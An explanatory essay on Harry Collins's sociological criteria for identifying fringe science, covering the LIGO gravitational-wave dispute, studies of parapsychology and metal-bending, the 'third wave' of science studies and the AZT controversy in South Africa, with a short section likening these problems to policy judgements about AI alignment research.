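# Sociological criteria for identifying fringe science, and their application to AI alignment research

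## Why would a policy-maker need a sociological test for fringe science?

Fringe science is work that its authors present as science but that the relevant scientific community ignores or excludes. The term does not imply that the work is false. The mainstream is the researchers, journals and institutions whose shared judgement decides what a field treats as settled or open. Funding agencies, courts and ministries have to tell the two apart, mostly without being able to follow the technical argument. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, has proposed doing this by looking at what a group is trying to do and how it relates to other scientists, without judging who is right.

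Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, introduce the problem with a case about money. On 11 February 2016, the LIGO and Virgo collaborations published *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, which reported that LIGO's two American detectors, at Hanford and Livingston, had picked up a ripple in spacetime of the kind predicted by Einstein's general relativity. Mainstream physicists showed a remarkable consensus that the detection was sound. There was dissent elsewhere, including at least two full papers on viXra, a server that accepts nearly any paper and takes its name from arXiv, the server most physicists use, spelled backwards. S. J. Crothers offered a "critical analysis" of the detection, and R. T. Cahill gave an alternative account involving a network of "quantum gravity detectors". Collins and colleagues say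 that criticism emerged "within days", but these two papers have viXra numbers from March 2016, weeks after the announcement.

If the alternative accounts were right, funders had wasted the roughly one billion dollars they spent on detecting gravitational waves, and would waste the next billion, which physicists wanted for a new astronomy built on the discovery. Collins and colleagues chose this dispute about black holes because only funding is at stake, so a policy-maker can't rely on other considerations to decide. With tobacco or global warming, so many considerations point the same way that a policy-maker hardly needs a theory of the fringe to know what to do.

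### Reading the papers

Suppose an official at the funding agency tries to decide between the discovery paper and the two from viXra. Their appearance will not help her much. arXiv screens submissions, but nearly all the papers it rejects look just like the ones it accepts. Collins and colleagues illustrate this by printing an extract from an arXiv paper next to one from a fringe journal, without saying which is which. The mathematics in the two looks much alike.

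A policy-maker doesn't have time to learn the physics herself. Much of what physicists know about their field is unwritten. They pick it up by working among other physicists, and Collins and Weinel (2011), in *Transmuted Expertise*, say that such sustained contact is the only known way to get it. An outsider can do this. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, describes a trial in which a gravitational-wave physicist set technical questions, Collins and another physicist answered them without looking anything up, and a panel of physicists tried to guess whose answers were whose. Collins did better than the physicist. But he had been studying the field for about thirty years by then, and a funding agency has to decide by the next budget round.

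### Asking the scientists

Asking scientists can help a policy-maker identify fringe science, but it isn't enough, because people on the fringe also think of themselves as scientists, and some have scientific degrees. In 2014 Bartlett attended the conference of the Natural Philosophy Alliance, an organisation of people opposed to mainstream physics. At least nine of the 23 listed presenters had doctoral-level degrees in physics or a related subject, and a handful held university posts.

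Collins defines an expert as someone who has become a member of a specialist community through long contact with it, so two experts can disagree fiercely and both still be experts. Defining an expert as someone who is usually right would not help the official, since she would have to know who is right before she could find the experts.

LIGO did face disagreement of that kind. In June 2017 a group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen posted a paper on arXiv that re-analysed LIGO's public data, using methods as close as possible to LIGO's own, and questioned the detection. Ian Harry, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, replied on behalf of the LIGO collaboration in *A Response to "On the time lags of the LIGO signals"*. He argued that problems in the data analysis made the paper incorrect, and he pointed readers to online tools they could use to check for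 themselves. Mainstream physicists, by contrast, mostly ignore papers like the two on viXra. An official who has only the texts sees three papers that challenge LIGO's account and can't tell from them why one got an answer.

Collins and colleagues concede that in practice funders will follow the mainstream anyway, so for LIGO a test would add little beyond a justification. Such a justification is useful when a politician dismisses the consensus on climate change as "the mere opinions of experts", because repeating that the experts agree will not persuade someone who already discounts their opinions. It is even more useful in a field where outsiders cannot easily see what the mainstream thinks.

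### Philosophers' rules and scientists' boundaries

Philosophers have long looked for a general rule to separate science from non-science, a problem they call demarcation. The best-known rule is Karl Popper's: a theory is scientific if some conceivable observation would show it to be false. But Gordin (2021) explains in *On the Fringe* that a failed prediction may only mean that an instrument malfunctioned. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1983 that the rule also counts flat-Earthers and other cranks as scientific if they can name an observation that would change their minds. He went on to call demarcation a pseudo-problem, but that does not help a policy-maker decide which research to fund.

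Institutions that have to judge scientific claims have developed their own tests. *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation*, which argues that different demarcation questions need different criteria, uses American courts as an example. *Frye v. United States* (1923) made "general acceptance" in the scientific community the test for scientific evidence. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) moved the emphasis to scientific method but kept community acceptance as one component. Judges who consider general acceptance are already using a sociological criterion. The essay also points out that sociological criteria are better suited to judging researchers and communities than to judging theories, and that they do not easily identify a fraud who works inside a respectable community.

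Scientists also decide what counts as science, and they have a stake in the answer. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) observed that while scholars argued over what makes science unique, the National Science Foundation was funding some physicists and no psychics. He used the term boundary-work for what scientists say and do to mark some people or claims as outside science. For instance, John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, contrasted science with religion and with practical engineering to win it public support. Gieryn found that scientists change their description of science to suit the dispute they are in, sometimes presenting it as empirical and sometimes as theoretical. A funder who simply adopts scientists' labels may therefore serve their interests as well as draw on their knowledge.

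### What a sociologist looks at instead

Collins and colleagues want a way to identify fringe science that doesn't rely only on the mainstream's judgment. They use Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life, meaning the shared practices and aims that define an activity. People take out mortgages in some societies and divine witches in others, and each practice makes sense only alongside the aims that go with it. Collins and colleagues call these defining aims "formative aspirations" ("formative intentions" in the 2017 paper). These aims guide even the members who fall short of them. A group can therefore copy the outward habits of science, such as annual conferences and awards, and still be doing something other than science.

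A sociological test relies heavily on a tension within the scientific form of life. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, argued in 1959 that science needs both shared authority over which questions and methods count and individuals who strike out on their own. He called the pull between them the essential tension. The mathematician Grigori Perelman acted largely independently when he bypassed the journals with his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous open problem, but he posted it on arXiv, where other mathematicians could check it and did. The Natural Philosophy Alliance has abandoned shared authority altogether, and officially accepts no authority in science "except logic and empirical data".

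Kuhn's argument may need some updating. According to *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024), it relies on assumptions that held for past science, when individuals worked within isolated disciplines, which is a reason to be cautious about applying it to a field that draws on several disciplines.

Insiders also have what Collins and colleagues call domain discrimination, a largely unspoken ability to tell which people and papers in their field deserve attention. Michael Berry, a former editor of the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*, described it this way: "You instantly know if a paper is junk". The official at the funding agency lacks this ability, but she does have the ordinary social judgement that people use on salesmen and politicians. Collins and Weinel call this judgement transmuted expertise when someone applies it to a technical question. The Parliament of Australia's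 *Expertise and public policy* reviews several strategies of this kind, warns that all of them have problems, and suggests that they become more reliable in combination.

### Three questions to keep apart

People often confuse three questions: whether a claim is true, whether the activity behind it is science, and whether policy should start from it. The sociological approach makes little sense unless we keep them separate.

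An official who learns that a group is on the fringe cannot conclude that its claims are false. Popper, whom Gordin quotes, granted that a pseudoscience may happen to stumble on the truth. Work can also be science even if its claims are wrong. Joseph Weber, an American physicist, claimed in the early 1970s to have detected gravitational waves, and his colleagues came to reject the result. Collins and colleagues still use him as an example of a scientist, because he wanted to preserve the existing observational nature of science.

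Whether policy should start from a claim is a separate question, largely because policy-makers have less time than scientists. A scientist can spend a career defending an idea that everyone else has dropped, and the few who turn out to be right are honoured for it. A ministry usually has to act long before then. Collins and colleagues hold that in a democracy policy-makers should *begin* from the mainstream consensus, which leaves room for other considerations before they finish. That room is useful because, according to Fileva's *What Do Experts Know?*, what experts offer as expert opinion often contains values from outside their own field. For example, LIGO's physicists can say whether they detected a wave, but their physics gives them no special standing on whether the detection was worth a billion dollars.

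Collins and colleagues use eight characteristics of how a group works to assess whether its activity is science, and they use the answer to advise where policy should start. They leave it to scientists to decide whether the group's claims are true.

### The same problem in artificial intelligence

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, and includes work on the catastrophes that might follow from failure. An official who has to decide whether to fund it, or whether to regulate on the strength of its warnings, is in much the same position as LIGO's funder. She cannot check the technical arguments herself. If she asks the scientists, she has to choose between two overlapping groups: people who work on alignment, and researchers from the whole of machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data.

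In some respects, a policy-maker assessing AI alignment research is in a worse position than LIGO's funder was. The funder risked wasting money, but she could also neglect a danger that turns out to be real. Some of the claims concern systems that nobody has built yet, so sceptics have no data from them to re-analyse. The mainstream view on gravitational waves was also clear, whereas she has to find out whether machine-learning researchers have a consensus on alignment before she can start from it.

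## What did Collins and Pinch find when they studied parapsychology?

In the 1970s Collins and Trevor Pinch, both then sociologists at the University of Bath, studied how scientists keep parapsychology out of science. Parapsychology investigates extrasensory perception (getting information without the known senses) and psychokinesis (affecting objects by thought alone), both of which parapsychologists call "psi". Parapsychologists run controlled experiments and publish in their own journals, but much of the scientific community denies that they are doing science. Collins and Pinch wanted to explain how that rejection worked. They did not try to settle whether psi exists, and Collins did not set out to help officials identify fringe science.

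### Explaining accepted and rejected beliefs alike

People tend to explain true and false beliefs differently. They cite evidence to explain why physicists believe in electrons, but wishful thinking to explain why someone believes in telepathy. To avoid this, some sociologists adopted a rule called symmetry, which requires them to explain accepted and rejected beliefs by the same kinds of cause, so they can't explain one side's belief in a dispute by saying it's true.

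A sociologist who follows the symmetry rule explains belief and disbelief in the same way. For example, Catholic doctrine holds that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. The sociologist would explain both a Catholic's belief in this and a Protestant's disbelief by their upbringing, schooling and the company they keep. The rule doesn't determine whether the bread and wine actually change.

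Collins had already taken this approach to Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Physicists had to decide whose detectors worked, but they could not judge a detector by whether it found the waves while they disagreed about whether there were any to find. Collins concluded that evidence and logic alone did not force the physicists to agree, and that they negotiated what would count as a competent experiment.

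Parapsychology was a harder case than gravitational waves. Physics already allowed for gravitational waves, so both sides of the Weber dispute could at least take the possibility seriously. The obvious explanation for the rejection of psi is that the experiments don't show anything. Under the symmetry principle, a sociologist can't rely on that explanation, so he has to see whether he can account for the rejection without it. Parapsychology was also useful for Collins to study because people argue so fiercely about fringe science that they use nearly every tactic in the open.

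Pinch and Collins (1979) argued in *Is anti-science not-science?* that "anti-scientific" describes things people do at particular times, not a set of ideas. If they are right, deciding whether telepathy is anti-scientific means looking at how people study it and why their opponents want to use the word, rather than at the idea itself.

### Two places where scientists argue

Collins and Pinch (1979), in *The construction of the paranormal*, distinguished two forums in which scientists argued about parapsychology. The constitutive forum consists of theorising and experiment, and the related publication and criticism in journals and at conferences. The contingent forum consists of everything else scientists do in connection with their work, including gossip, articles in popular magazines, funding decisions and recruitment.

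Collins and Pinch argued that informal talk among scientists affects what counts as knowledge, although on the usual view of science only the constitutive forum should. Suppose that lunchtime gossip persuades an editor that a field is disreputable, and he returns its papers unread. The results never reach the journals, and other scientists can then say truthfully that the literature contains no evidence. Collins and Pinch also argued that experiments and formal criticism are as much a social product as the gossip is.

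Scientists who reject parapsychology oppose it in both forums. In the constitutive forum, they criticise the experiments. *Investigating the Paranormal*, a critical review, describes laboratory work in which people who claimed no psychic powers matched two feats of Uri Geller, the Israeli performer famous for bending spoons: starting stopped watches and drawing the contents of sealed envelopes. Critics also appeal to general standards of scientific method, objecting that the field's results are not repeatable or that no theory accounts for them. They also allege fraud. According to Roe, in *Fraud in Science and Parapsychology*, mainstream textbooks describe the field's history as full of cheating by experimenters. Roe, who is a parapsychologist, disputes that description.

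*Science, Nonscience and Rejected Knowledge* (Irwin, 2007) identifies major shifts over time in the reasons scientists give for dismissing parapsychology. This is some evidence for Collins and Pinch, since if scientists kept dismissing the field while their reasons changed, the dismissal probably rests partly on something else. But it isn't conclusive, because parapsychologists changed their methods over the same period, and critics would have had to change their objections in response.

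In the contingent forum, journals and funders can turn parapsychologists away without addressing their results. The anthropologist Hess (1992) describes in *Disciplining Heterodoxy, Circumventing Discipline* how this exclusion can reinforce itself. Parapsychologists who can't get into the main journals start their own, and editors of the main journals then tell them to publish there. He also reports that one researcher's grant application came back with a summary of hostile reviews. About a year later, she met a member of the reviewing committee whose very favourable report the agency had left out of the summary. In Britain, a public scheme for new businesses at first refused to support Serena Roney-Dougal because her proposal covered clairvoyance and the occult. It later accepted her on condition that she taught other subjects.

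Parapsychologists also have tactics for gaining acceptance. They adopt the methods of orthodox science, sometimes applying them more strictly than orthodox scientists do. In 1975 the Parapsychological Association, their professional body, adopted a policy against reporting only favourable results, a problem that psychologists were slow to tackle in their own field. Parapsychologists have also spoken at meetings of mainstream bodies such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Some choose terms that claim less. One researcher told Hess that she was unhappy even with "extrasensory perception" because the term assumed so much theory.

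Parapsychologists have also accepted a criticism from outside science. The magician James Randi planted accomplices in a psi laboratory, where they tricked several researchers into accepting them as genuine psychics. Zetetic Scholar (1983), a journal that published exchanges between believers and sceptics, reported that the Parapsychological Association was now asking magicians' societies for members who could advise its researchers. The journal's editor, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, had proposed this two years earlier but thought Randi's hoax might have sped it up.

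Another tactic is to accuse the critics of breaking the rules of science. When the American Psychological Association refused to make one parapsychologist a fellow, a well-placed acquaintance told her that her research on extrasensory perception was the reason. She reapplied with a letter in which she feigned naivety, suggesting that the refusal was a clerical error and mentioning the remote possibility that someone had denied her academic freedom. A few months later the association accepted her without explanation.

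The chapter's subtitle, "Nothing Unscientific Is Happening", comes from this contest, in which each side tries to show that only the other is being unscientific. The subtitle also fits Collins and Pinch's conclusion. If scientists everywhere use allegiances and reputations to decide what to believe, then neither the parapsychologists nor the people shutting them out were departing from science as scientists practise it.

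### Bending metal

In November 1973 the BBC broadcast an interview in which Geller appeared to bend keys and cutlery. Some physicists took an interest, and children around Britain began to say they could do it too. In *Frames of Meaning*, Collins and Pinch (1982) used this episode to study what happens when scientists move between two incompatible ways of seeing the world. Kuhn had argued that scientists before and after a revolution may lack a common standard for comparing their theories, which philosophers call incommensurability. The physicists who took an interest in Geller had trained in one set of assumptions and were starting to work with another. Collins and Pinch followed them and also worked as experimenters in metal-bending studies.

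The physicists' own tests show why the matter was hard to settle. Psi Encyclopedia's *Metal-Bending Research*, published by the Society for Psychical Research and sympathetic to the claims, describes a test by John Taylor, a mathematics professor at King's College London. Taylor taped a twenty-centimetre brass strip to the base of a letter scale and asked Geller to stroke it with one finger. The scale, which could register a quarter of an ounce, never showed more than half an ounce of downward pressure, yet the strip bent upwards by ten degrees. The scale's needle also bent, by seventy degrees, while Taylor watched.

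If you think metal-bending is possible, the scale readings show that Geller did not use force; if not, they show that he used force in some way the scale did not detect, perhaps while Taylor was looking elsewhere. The bent needle can likewise be interpreted as a second paranormal effect or as a sign that someone had handled the apparatus.

John Hasted, professor of experimental physics at Birkbeck College, used more elaborate equipment. He attached strain gauges, which detect tiny deformations, to pieces of metal and connected them to a chart recorder. He asked his subjects, many of them children, to affect the metal without touching it, and used dummy gauges and video recordings as controls. Hasted obtained signals, but they didn't simply weaken with distance. In one experiment a fork bent while a nearer metal strip was unaffected. Hasted inferred that the effect had a "centre of action"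 that moved from one experiment to the next. A sceptic would take this irregularity as evidence that the gauges were picking up something else.

Hasted also found that the strongest effects often came when a subject relaxed after a period of concentration. Parapsychologists would expect this, since they have seen a similar "release of effort" in other experiments. But an observer is also likely to relax when the subject stops trying, which makes it easier for the subject to cheat.

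Two French scientists, Crussard and Bouvaist, reported that Jean-Pierre Girard could bend bars that normal human strength could not, but other French researchers tested him under controlled conditions and found no evidence of this. Briefly's *Experiment puts 'spoon bending' to the test* summarises an item from *Nature*, some fifty years old, in which people who claimed to bend spoons by stroking them failed to convince researchers. Collins and Pinch found that failures like these don't end the argument in parapsychology, because believers can attribute them to the nature of the phenomenon.

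The same thing was happening long before Geller. Lamont (2012), in *The Making of Extraordinary Psychological Phenomena*, traces it back to the mesmerists of the 1840s, who claimed that people in a trance could see while blindfolded. He looks at three kinds of evidence that appear to count against such claims:

- When a clairvoyant failed, supporters replied that a trick would have worked every time, so the failure was evidence of honesty.
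- When a conjuror produced the same effects by trickery, some spectators decided that he had real powers and was wrong to deny them.
- When George Goble, a well-known clairvoyant, confessed in 1845 to cheating, his mentor blamed the confessed fraud on the same mesmeric state that was supposed to make him clairvoyant.

Lamont points out that sceptics are just as well protected. They can always say that the observer made a mistake or that somebody cheated, without having to explain how. We all reason like this at a magic show, where we assume there was a trick even if we can't work out how the magician did it.

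### Can anything refute the suspicion of fraud?

Critics said that psi was unscientific because its results weren't repeatable, no observation could refute it and it had no proper theory. In a separate paper in 1979, Pinch applied the same three standards to the critics' preferred explanation for the results, that somebody had cheated.

The fraud explanation does badly on these standards, and worst on falsifiability. Suppose an experimenter gets a positive result and a critic suggests that the subject peeked. If the experimenter gets another positive result with the subject in a different room, the critic can suggest that the subject had an accomplice. If the experimenter removes everyone else from the building, the critic can suspect the experimenter. Failing to catch anyone cheating doesn't refute the critic, because a skilled cheat would avoid detection. Pinch concluded that scientists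 treat fraud as the scientific explanation and psi as the unscientific one because fraud fits what they already believe about the world, not because of these standards.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, makes this more precise. The odds of fraud against psi after an experiment equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the result given fraud and divided by its probability given psi. If a positive result is equally likely under fraud and psi, it doesn't change the odds. Someone who began by thinking fraud a million times more likely than psi still thinks so afterward, and a convinced parapsychologist stays as convinced as before.

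Pinch's argument works well against a general suspicion of fraud but less well against a specific accusation. A claim that a particular person altered particular records can turn out to be wrong, and sometimes it turns out to be right. *Investigating the paranormal* counts S. G. Soal, a University of London mathematician whose experiments had been among the most impressive in the field, as one of the apparent frauds that critics have uncovered. Good controls also make it harder to get a positive result by fraud, so they make fraud a less likely explanation for one, provided that people agree the controls were good.

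Pinch traced the preference for fraud as an explanation to what seems plausible in a particular scientific culture. A critic could accept that and still think the preference reasonable. We know from long experience that people cheat, whereas bending a spoon by thought would need something that isn't part of known physics. Physics is part of a culture, but it also has a great deal of evidence behind it.

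Taylor's change of mind is a test of this. In 1975 he wrote that fraud clearly did not explain metal-bending. He then looked for an electromagnetic mechanism, the only kind he thought viable, and didn't find one. By 1980 he was writing, "We have searched for the supernatural and not found it", and he put most of the evidence down to poor experiments and gullibility. His view of what was physically possible led him to reinterpret what he had seen Geller do to the brass strip, much as Pinch would predict. But he reached his conclusion through research that failed, which is how the critics say scientists came to reject psi.

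### Did scientists reject psi because the experiments failed?

Critics have a simpler explanation than the sociologists, which is that parapsychologists have had a long time to produce an experiment that others can repeat and haven't managed it. In 1987 a committee of the US National Research Council found no scientific justification, in 130 years of research, for believing in parapsychological phenomena. Later disputes, such as the one about Daryl Bem's experiments, have also been about replication. If scientists reject the field because its experiments haven't been repeatable, then gossip and closed journals are consequences of the rejection and don't explain it.

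Collins had a reply to this from his work on gravitational waves. A failed replication counts against a result only if the experimenter did it properly, and the two sides disagree about what that involves. Parapsychologists say that psi is elusive, so a laboratory that doesn't find it may have had the wrong conditions. Critics say that a laboratory that does find it must have made a mistake. Neither outcome forces the other side to give way. Collins went so far as to write that the regularity of "our institutionalized beliefs" imposes itself on the world, rather than the world's regularity imposing itself on our senses.

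Even some other sociologists of science found that too strong. Lamont cites an objection by Barnes, Bloor and Henry, who belonged to the same broad movement as Collins. They pointed out that parapsychologists themselves distinguish positive findings from negative ones, and that something in the physical world most likely prompts the distinction. Lamont's own history supports this. Believers did find ways to explain failures, but they had to work at it, and they would have had nothing to explain if the world had not affected what they observed.

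Collins's reply is best taken as a claim about what evidence can compel people to believe. It's a good claim, since many parapsychologists know about the failed experiments and have kept going. But the critics claim that failed experiments in fact persuaded most scientists, and evidence can persuade people without compelling them. To show that the critics are wrong, Collins and Pinch would need cases in which scientists turned against parapsychology for reasons that had nothing to do with its results.

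### How universities treated parapsychologists

Hess collected cases that bear on this. He wrote to thirteen prominent parapsychologists in North America, and six gave detailed answers about their careers. At the Parapsychological Association's meeting in Washington in August 1990, he spoke to twenty people who held academic or research posts in the United States and worked on psi or were interested in it. Thirteen of the twenty reported some prejudice. Hess recorded longer interviews with eight of them. He refers to everyone as "she" because the field had so few women that giving people's real genders might have identified them.

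One of the researchers described an interview for a place on a leading graduate programme. A famous scientist called her proposed project brilliant, then asked about a laboratory where she had worked. When she told him that it did parapsychology, his manner changed at once. He said that he was extremely prejudiced against the field, that "people like you" made life hard for people like him, and that she might try California. Her project was on an orthodox topic, so failed psi experiments can't have given him a reason to think less of it.

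Other cases involved more senior people. A research director offered one psychologist a job on condition that she publish no parapsychology. She offered to publish it under her home address, without naming his institute, but he still refused. He explained that his own subject was already hard enough to defend and that he didn't want further disgrace. Another researcher had tested five thousand people for precognition, asking each to guess a hundred numbers that a computer had not yet generated. The department's chairman objected to the work but could not stop it while her collaborator was there. On the day the collaborator left for another university, the chairman locked her out of her office and had the data cards burned.

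The psychologist who had turned down the research director's job later applied for tenure at a university, with a strong record in other fields. The university denied her tenure, saying its committee had found her record marginal. Committee members told her privately that they had thought it the strongest they had ever seen from an assistant professor. She later learned that a colleague had complained to their superiors about her interest in parapsychology. She gave herself two weeks before she would resign and call a press conference, and she let the administration know that reporters were phoning her. Students protested on her behalf. The university gave her tenure the day before her deadline.

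Many parapsychologists avoided this kind of trouble by planning ahead. Some kept quiet about psi until they had tenure, and others established a reputation in an orthodox field first. One chose both of her academic posts partly because her interests would be safe there. These precautions suggest that universities didn't judge parapsychologists only by their results.

These are the researchers' own accounts of their setbacks, and Hess did not hear from the committees. Some of the researchers acknowledged other explanations. One who had failed to get tenure, and whose colleague had wanted to "get the ghosts out of the curriculum", admitted that she hadn't published enough. Another pointed out that departments usually hire for a specific teaching need, and that someone who has spent years on psi may not be the best candidate. Hess had no comparison group of psychologists with other unusual interests,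 and he said he was not trying to measure how well such control works. His sample may also understate the problem, because it was mostly people who had managed to stay in research.

Even so, his cases answer part of the critics' objection. Scientists did penalise people for an association with parapsychology without looking at their data, and in the case of the data cards a chairman made sure nobody could. But Hess can't tell us where the interviewer or the research director got their low opinion of the field. They may have got it from colleagues, from a fair reading of a century of disappointing experiments, or from colleagues who had once read them. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a field with few posts and little money will produce few good experiments, and the lack of good experiments gives universities a reason not to offer it posts and money.

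### Whose side is symmetry on?

Critics have also complained that symmetry helps the fringe. Collins and Pinch meant to be neutral, but scientists start out with nearly all the authority in a dispute with parapsychologists. A sociologist who declines to say that the scientists are right reduces that authority, while the parapsychologists have little to lose.

Some defenders of psi have used the sociologists' work in this way. *Letter sent to Nature, March 11, 1996* (1996) describes one defender's dispute with *Nature* over his letter criticising a book review. He suggested that his treatment might show some truth in the sociologists' theory that science is partly a "social construct". Parapsychologists have also cited Collins and Pinch when describing their field as a victim of scientists who police the limits of acceptable research.

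The sociologists respond that this misreads them. Their method explains how people came to reject psi and has no bearing on whether psi is real, so a parapsychologist who cites it as support reads too much into it. They also associated with critics as well as believers. Collins was a consulting editor of Zetetic Scholar, as were James Alcock and C. E. M. Hansel, two of parapsychology's best-known critics.

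The defence is logically sound, but it leaves policy-makers with a problem. Suppose a parapsychologist applies for public money and says that universities have unfairly excluded her field. Collins and Pinch can help an official understand how the field was excluded, but they can't say whether to fund the research, because their method requires them to describe the scientists and the parapsychologists in the same terms.

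## Why did Collins turn from explaining the boundary to drawing one?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Robert Evans, another Cardiff sociologist, tried to give officials the guidance that Collins's parapsychology studies could not. Sociologists had been arguing for thirty years that scientists have no special access to the truth. Collins and Evans asked why, if that is so, anyone should give special weight to scientists' advice.

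Collins says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that his earlier work became swamped in postmodernism, a much larger movement with an "antiscience flavor". This was one reason he changed direction. He and Evans also had a practical reason. Politicians have to decide which experts to listen to before scientists have finished arguing, and sociologists had nothing to tell them at that stage.

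### Three waves

Collins and Evans divided the study of science into three waves, which they admitted simplified its history. In the first wave, in the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists wanted to explain and reinforce the success of science. They assumed that scientists could speak with authority, often even outside their own fields. In the second wave, which began in the early 1970s and includes the parapsychology studies, sociologists showed that experiments and theory are not enough to end a scientific dispute. Collins and Evans proposed a third wave, in which sociologists would accept those findings and still look for a reason to value expert advice.

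Collins and Evans thought the second wave had discredited the first, but they did not want the third to replace the second, because the two deal with different problems. A second-wave sociologist wants to know how scientists reach agreement, whereas a minister wants to know what to do while they still disagree. If she asks the sociologist who the experts are, he can only tell her to wait and see whose claims win. Collins and Evans therefore treated expertise as something real that people acquire through experience, and that a sociologist can look for during the dispute.

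They admitted that this might mean keeping their two kinds of work separate, and that they could not prove that specialists should have the last word in a specialised science. They wrote that "this is the kind of society we like", which is honest but won't persuade someone who would like a different kind.

### How far should the right to be heard extend?

When governments leave technical decisions to a small group of certified scientists, the public may refuse to accept the results. Collins and Evans called this the problem of legitimacy. Second-wave sociologists had dealt with it by showing that people without scientific qualifications often know things that matter to a decision. But once officials start listening to them, they need to know where to stop, which Collins and Evans called the problem of extension.

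They tried to solve it by distinguishing two kinds of expertise. Someone with contributory expertise can contribute to a field's work. Interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the field's specialists and analyse what they do, but not to do the work. Collins has interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics, for example, which is how he could answer technical questions well enough to pass for a physicist.

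Their main example is a study by the sociologist Brian Wynne of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. Fallout from Chernobyl had contaminated the hills where the sheep grazed, and the government sent scientists to advise. The farmers knew how the sheep behaved and where the rainwater went. They also lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant, so they had long experience of sheep exposed to radioactive waste. The scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice.

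Collins and Evans disagreed with the many readers who concluded from Wynne's study that ordinary members of the public have scientific expertise. They said that the farmers were specialists who had contributory expertise but no certificates. The scientists needed enough interactional expertise to learn from the farmers, and made little effort to get it.

The farmers also had a stake in the decision because they owned the sheep. To separate this stake from the farmers' expertise, Collins and Evans imagined that London financiers had bought the farms just before the explosion and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have the owners' right to a say, but the farmers would still be the ones who understood the sheep.

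The same approach can also reduce the public's role. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told viewers that nothing could convince them if this didn't. But there were no rails beyond the point of impact that might have pierced the flask, and no wheels on the wagon under it that might have dug into the ground and worsened the impact. Unlike specialists, most viewers could not see why this mattered.

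Collins and Evans also took standing away from most scientists, giving them no more technical authority than any other citizen on questions outside their specialism. Scientists who follow a dispute from a distance rely on simplified accounts of it, and often become more certain of the answer than the specialists are.

All this helps an official find the experts within a field, but it doesn't help her much in deciding which fields to listen to. Collins and Evans accepted that an astrologer can be an expert at astrology. They excluded astrology because astrologers' knowledge, unlike the farmers', is not continuous with that of the scientists working on the problem. They said they had almost nothing to add to this, but an official trying to identify fringe science would need more.

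### Who decides what the question is?

In June 2003, *Social Studies of Science*, which had published the paper, ran several responses. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Jasanoff (2003) objected that Collins and Evans had misunderstood why the public should take part in technical decisions. Citizens with no knowledge to add may still have good reason to challenge how experts have framed a problem, since the experts may otherwise give a sound answer to the wrong question. Jasanoff developed the point in *Technologies of Humility*, where she urged governments to examine how they frame a problem, who is vulnerable, and who gains and loses.

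Wynne made a related objection in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003). He thought Collins and Evans treated public disputes as if they were about propositions, statements that are either true or false. Scientists can measure whether the radioactivity in a sheep is above a limit, but a farmer may care more about whether he can trust the people who run Sellafield, or what will become of hill farming, and a measurement doesn't address either. Wynne (2008) complained that Collins and Evans had misread his work, and asked whether such disputes are about expertise at all, or about people's "concerns and meanings".

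Collins and Evans replied in the same issue with *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*. They had already accepted in 2002 that experts may not have been asked the questions that worry the public. They defend their position by dividing a decision into a technical phase and a political phase. Everyone with a stake can help decide which questions matter and what to do about the answers, but only people with relevant expertise should answer the technical questions. Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010), in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, recommended answering as many technical questions as is reasonable and publicising the answers, and insisted that the final decision is always political.

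This works well for questions like whether a drug reduces the spread of a virus, but less well for whether the drug is safe, because someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable and pharmacology alone can't settle that. In *No funeral bells*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) argue that knowledge and norms develop together in politics, in which case many questions will be hard to assign to either phase. An official who accepts this still needs to know whether scientists really disagree about the parts of a question that they can answer.

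### AZT in South Africa

The third wave's most important policy example came from a dispute in South Africa over AZT, a drug that acts against HIV. In 1994 doctors reported a trial in which they gave AZT to pregnant women with HIV to stop them passing the virus to their babies. The trial found that the drug reduced the risk by about two-thirds, though Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, gives the figure as about half. Regulators in many countries, including South Africa, approved the drug for this use. The South African government planned to set up pilot sites in every province but shelved the plan in late 1998, saying that the money would do more good if it was spent on teaching people how to avoid infection.

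A year later, on 28 October 1999, President Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason. He told the National Council of Provinces, parliament's second chamber, that many scientists had warned that AZT was dangerously toxic, and he urged members to read this literature on the internet.

Mbeki had come across the claim some months earlier. The economist Nicoli Nattrass cites an account in which the promoters of Virodene, a supposed South African AIDS remedy, told Mbeki in March 1999 about a newspaper debate over AZT. The debate was between the president of a society of HIV doctors and Anthony Brink, a lawyer with no medical training who had written an article called "AZT: A medicine from hell". Mbeki then read a draft of Brink's book, which covered only the drug's risks. He also seems to have read websites run by a small group who denied that HIV causes AIDS, some of whom blamed AIDS on drugs such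 as AZT.

The concern about toxicity had some basis. De Saille (2017), in *Duesberg, Mbeki and AZT*, notes that influential studies of the time reported severe side effects. But Mbeki's decision depended on whether the risks outweighed the benefits. Weinel searched for peer-reviewed papers which concluded that they did, and that doctors should therefore never use AZT. He found one, published in November 1999, after Mbeki's speech.

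Weinel dates the end of the controversy to 2003, when, he says, the courts forced the government to provide AZT. The Constitutional Court had already ordered the government in July 2002 to provide nevirapine, another drug that protects babies from infection.

Weinel roughly calculated how many infections the delay allowed. The government estimated that about 70,000 babies a year were catching HIV from their mothers. If AZT had prevented half of these infections for three years, it would have protected 105,000 babies. He did not estimate deaths, but he noted that without long-term treatment almost no infected child survived more than a few years.

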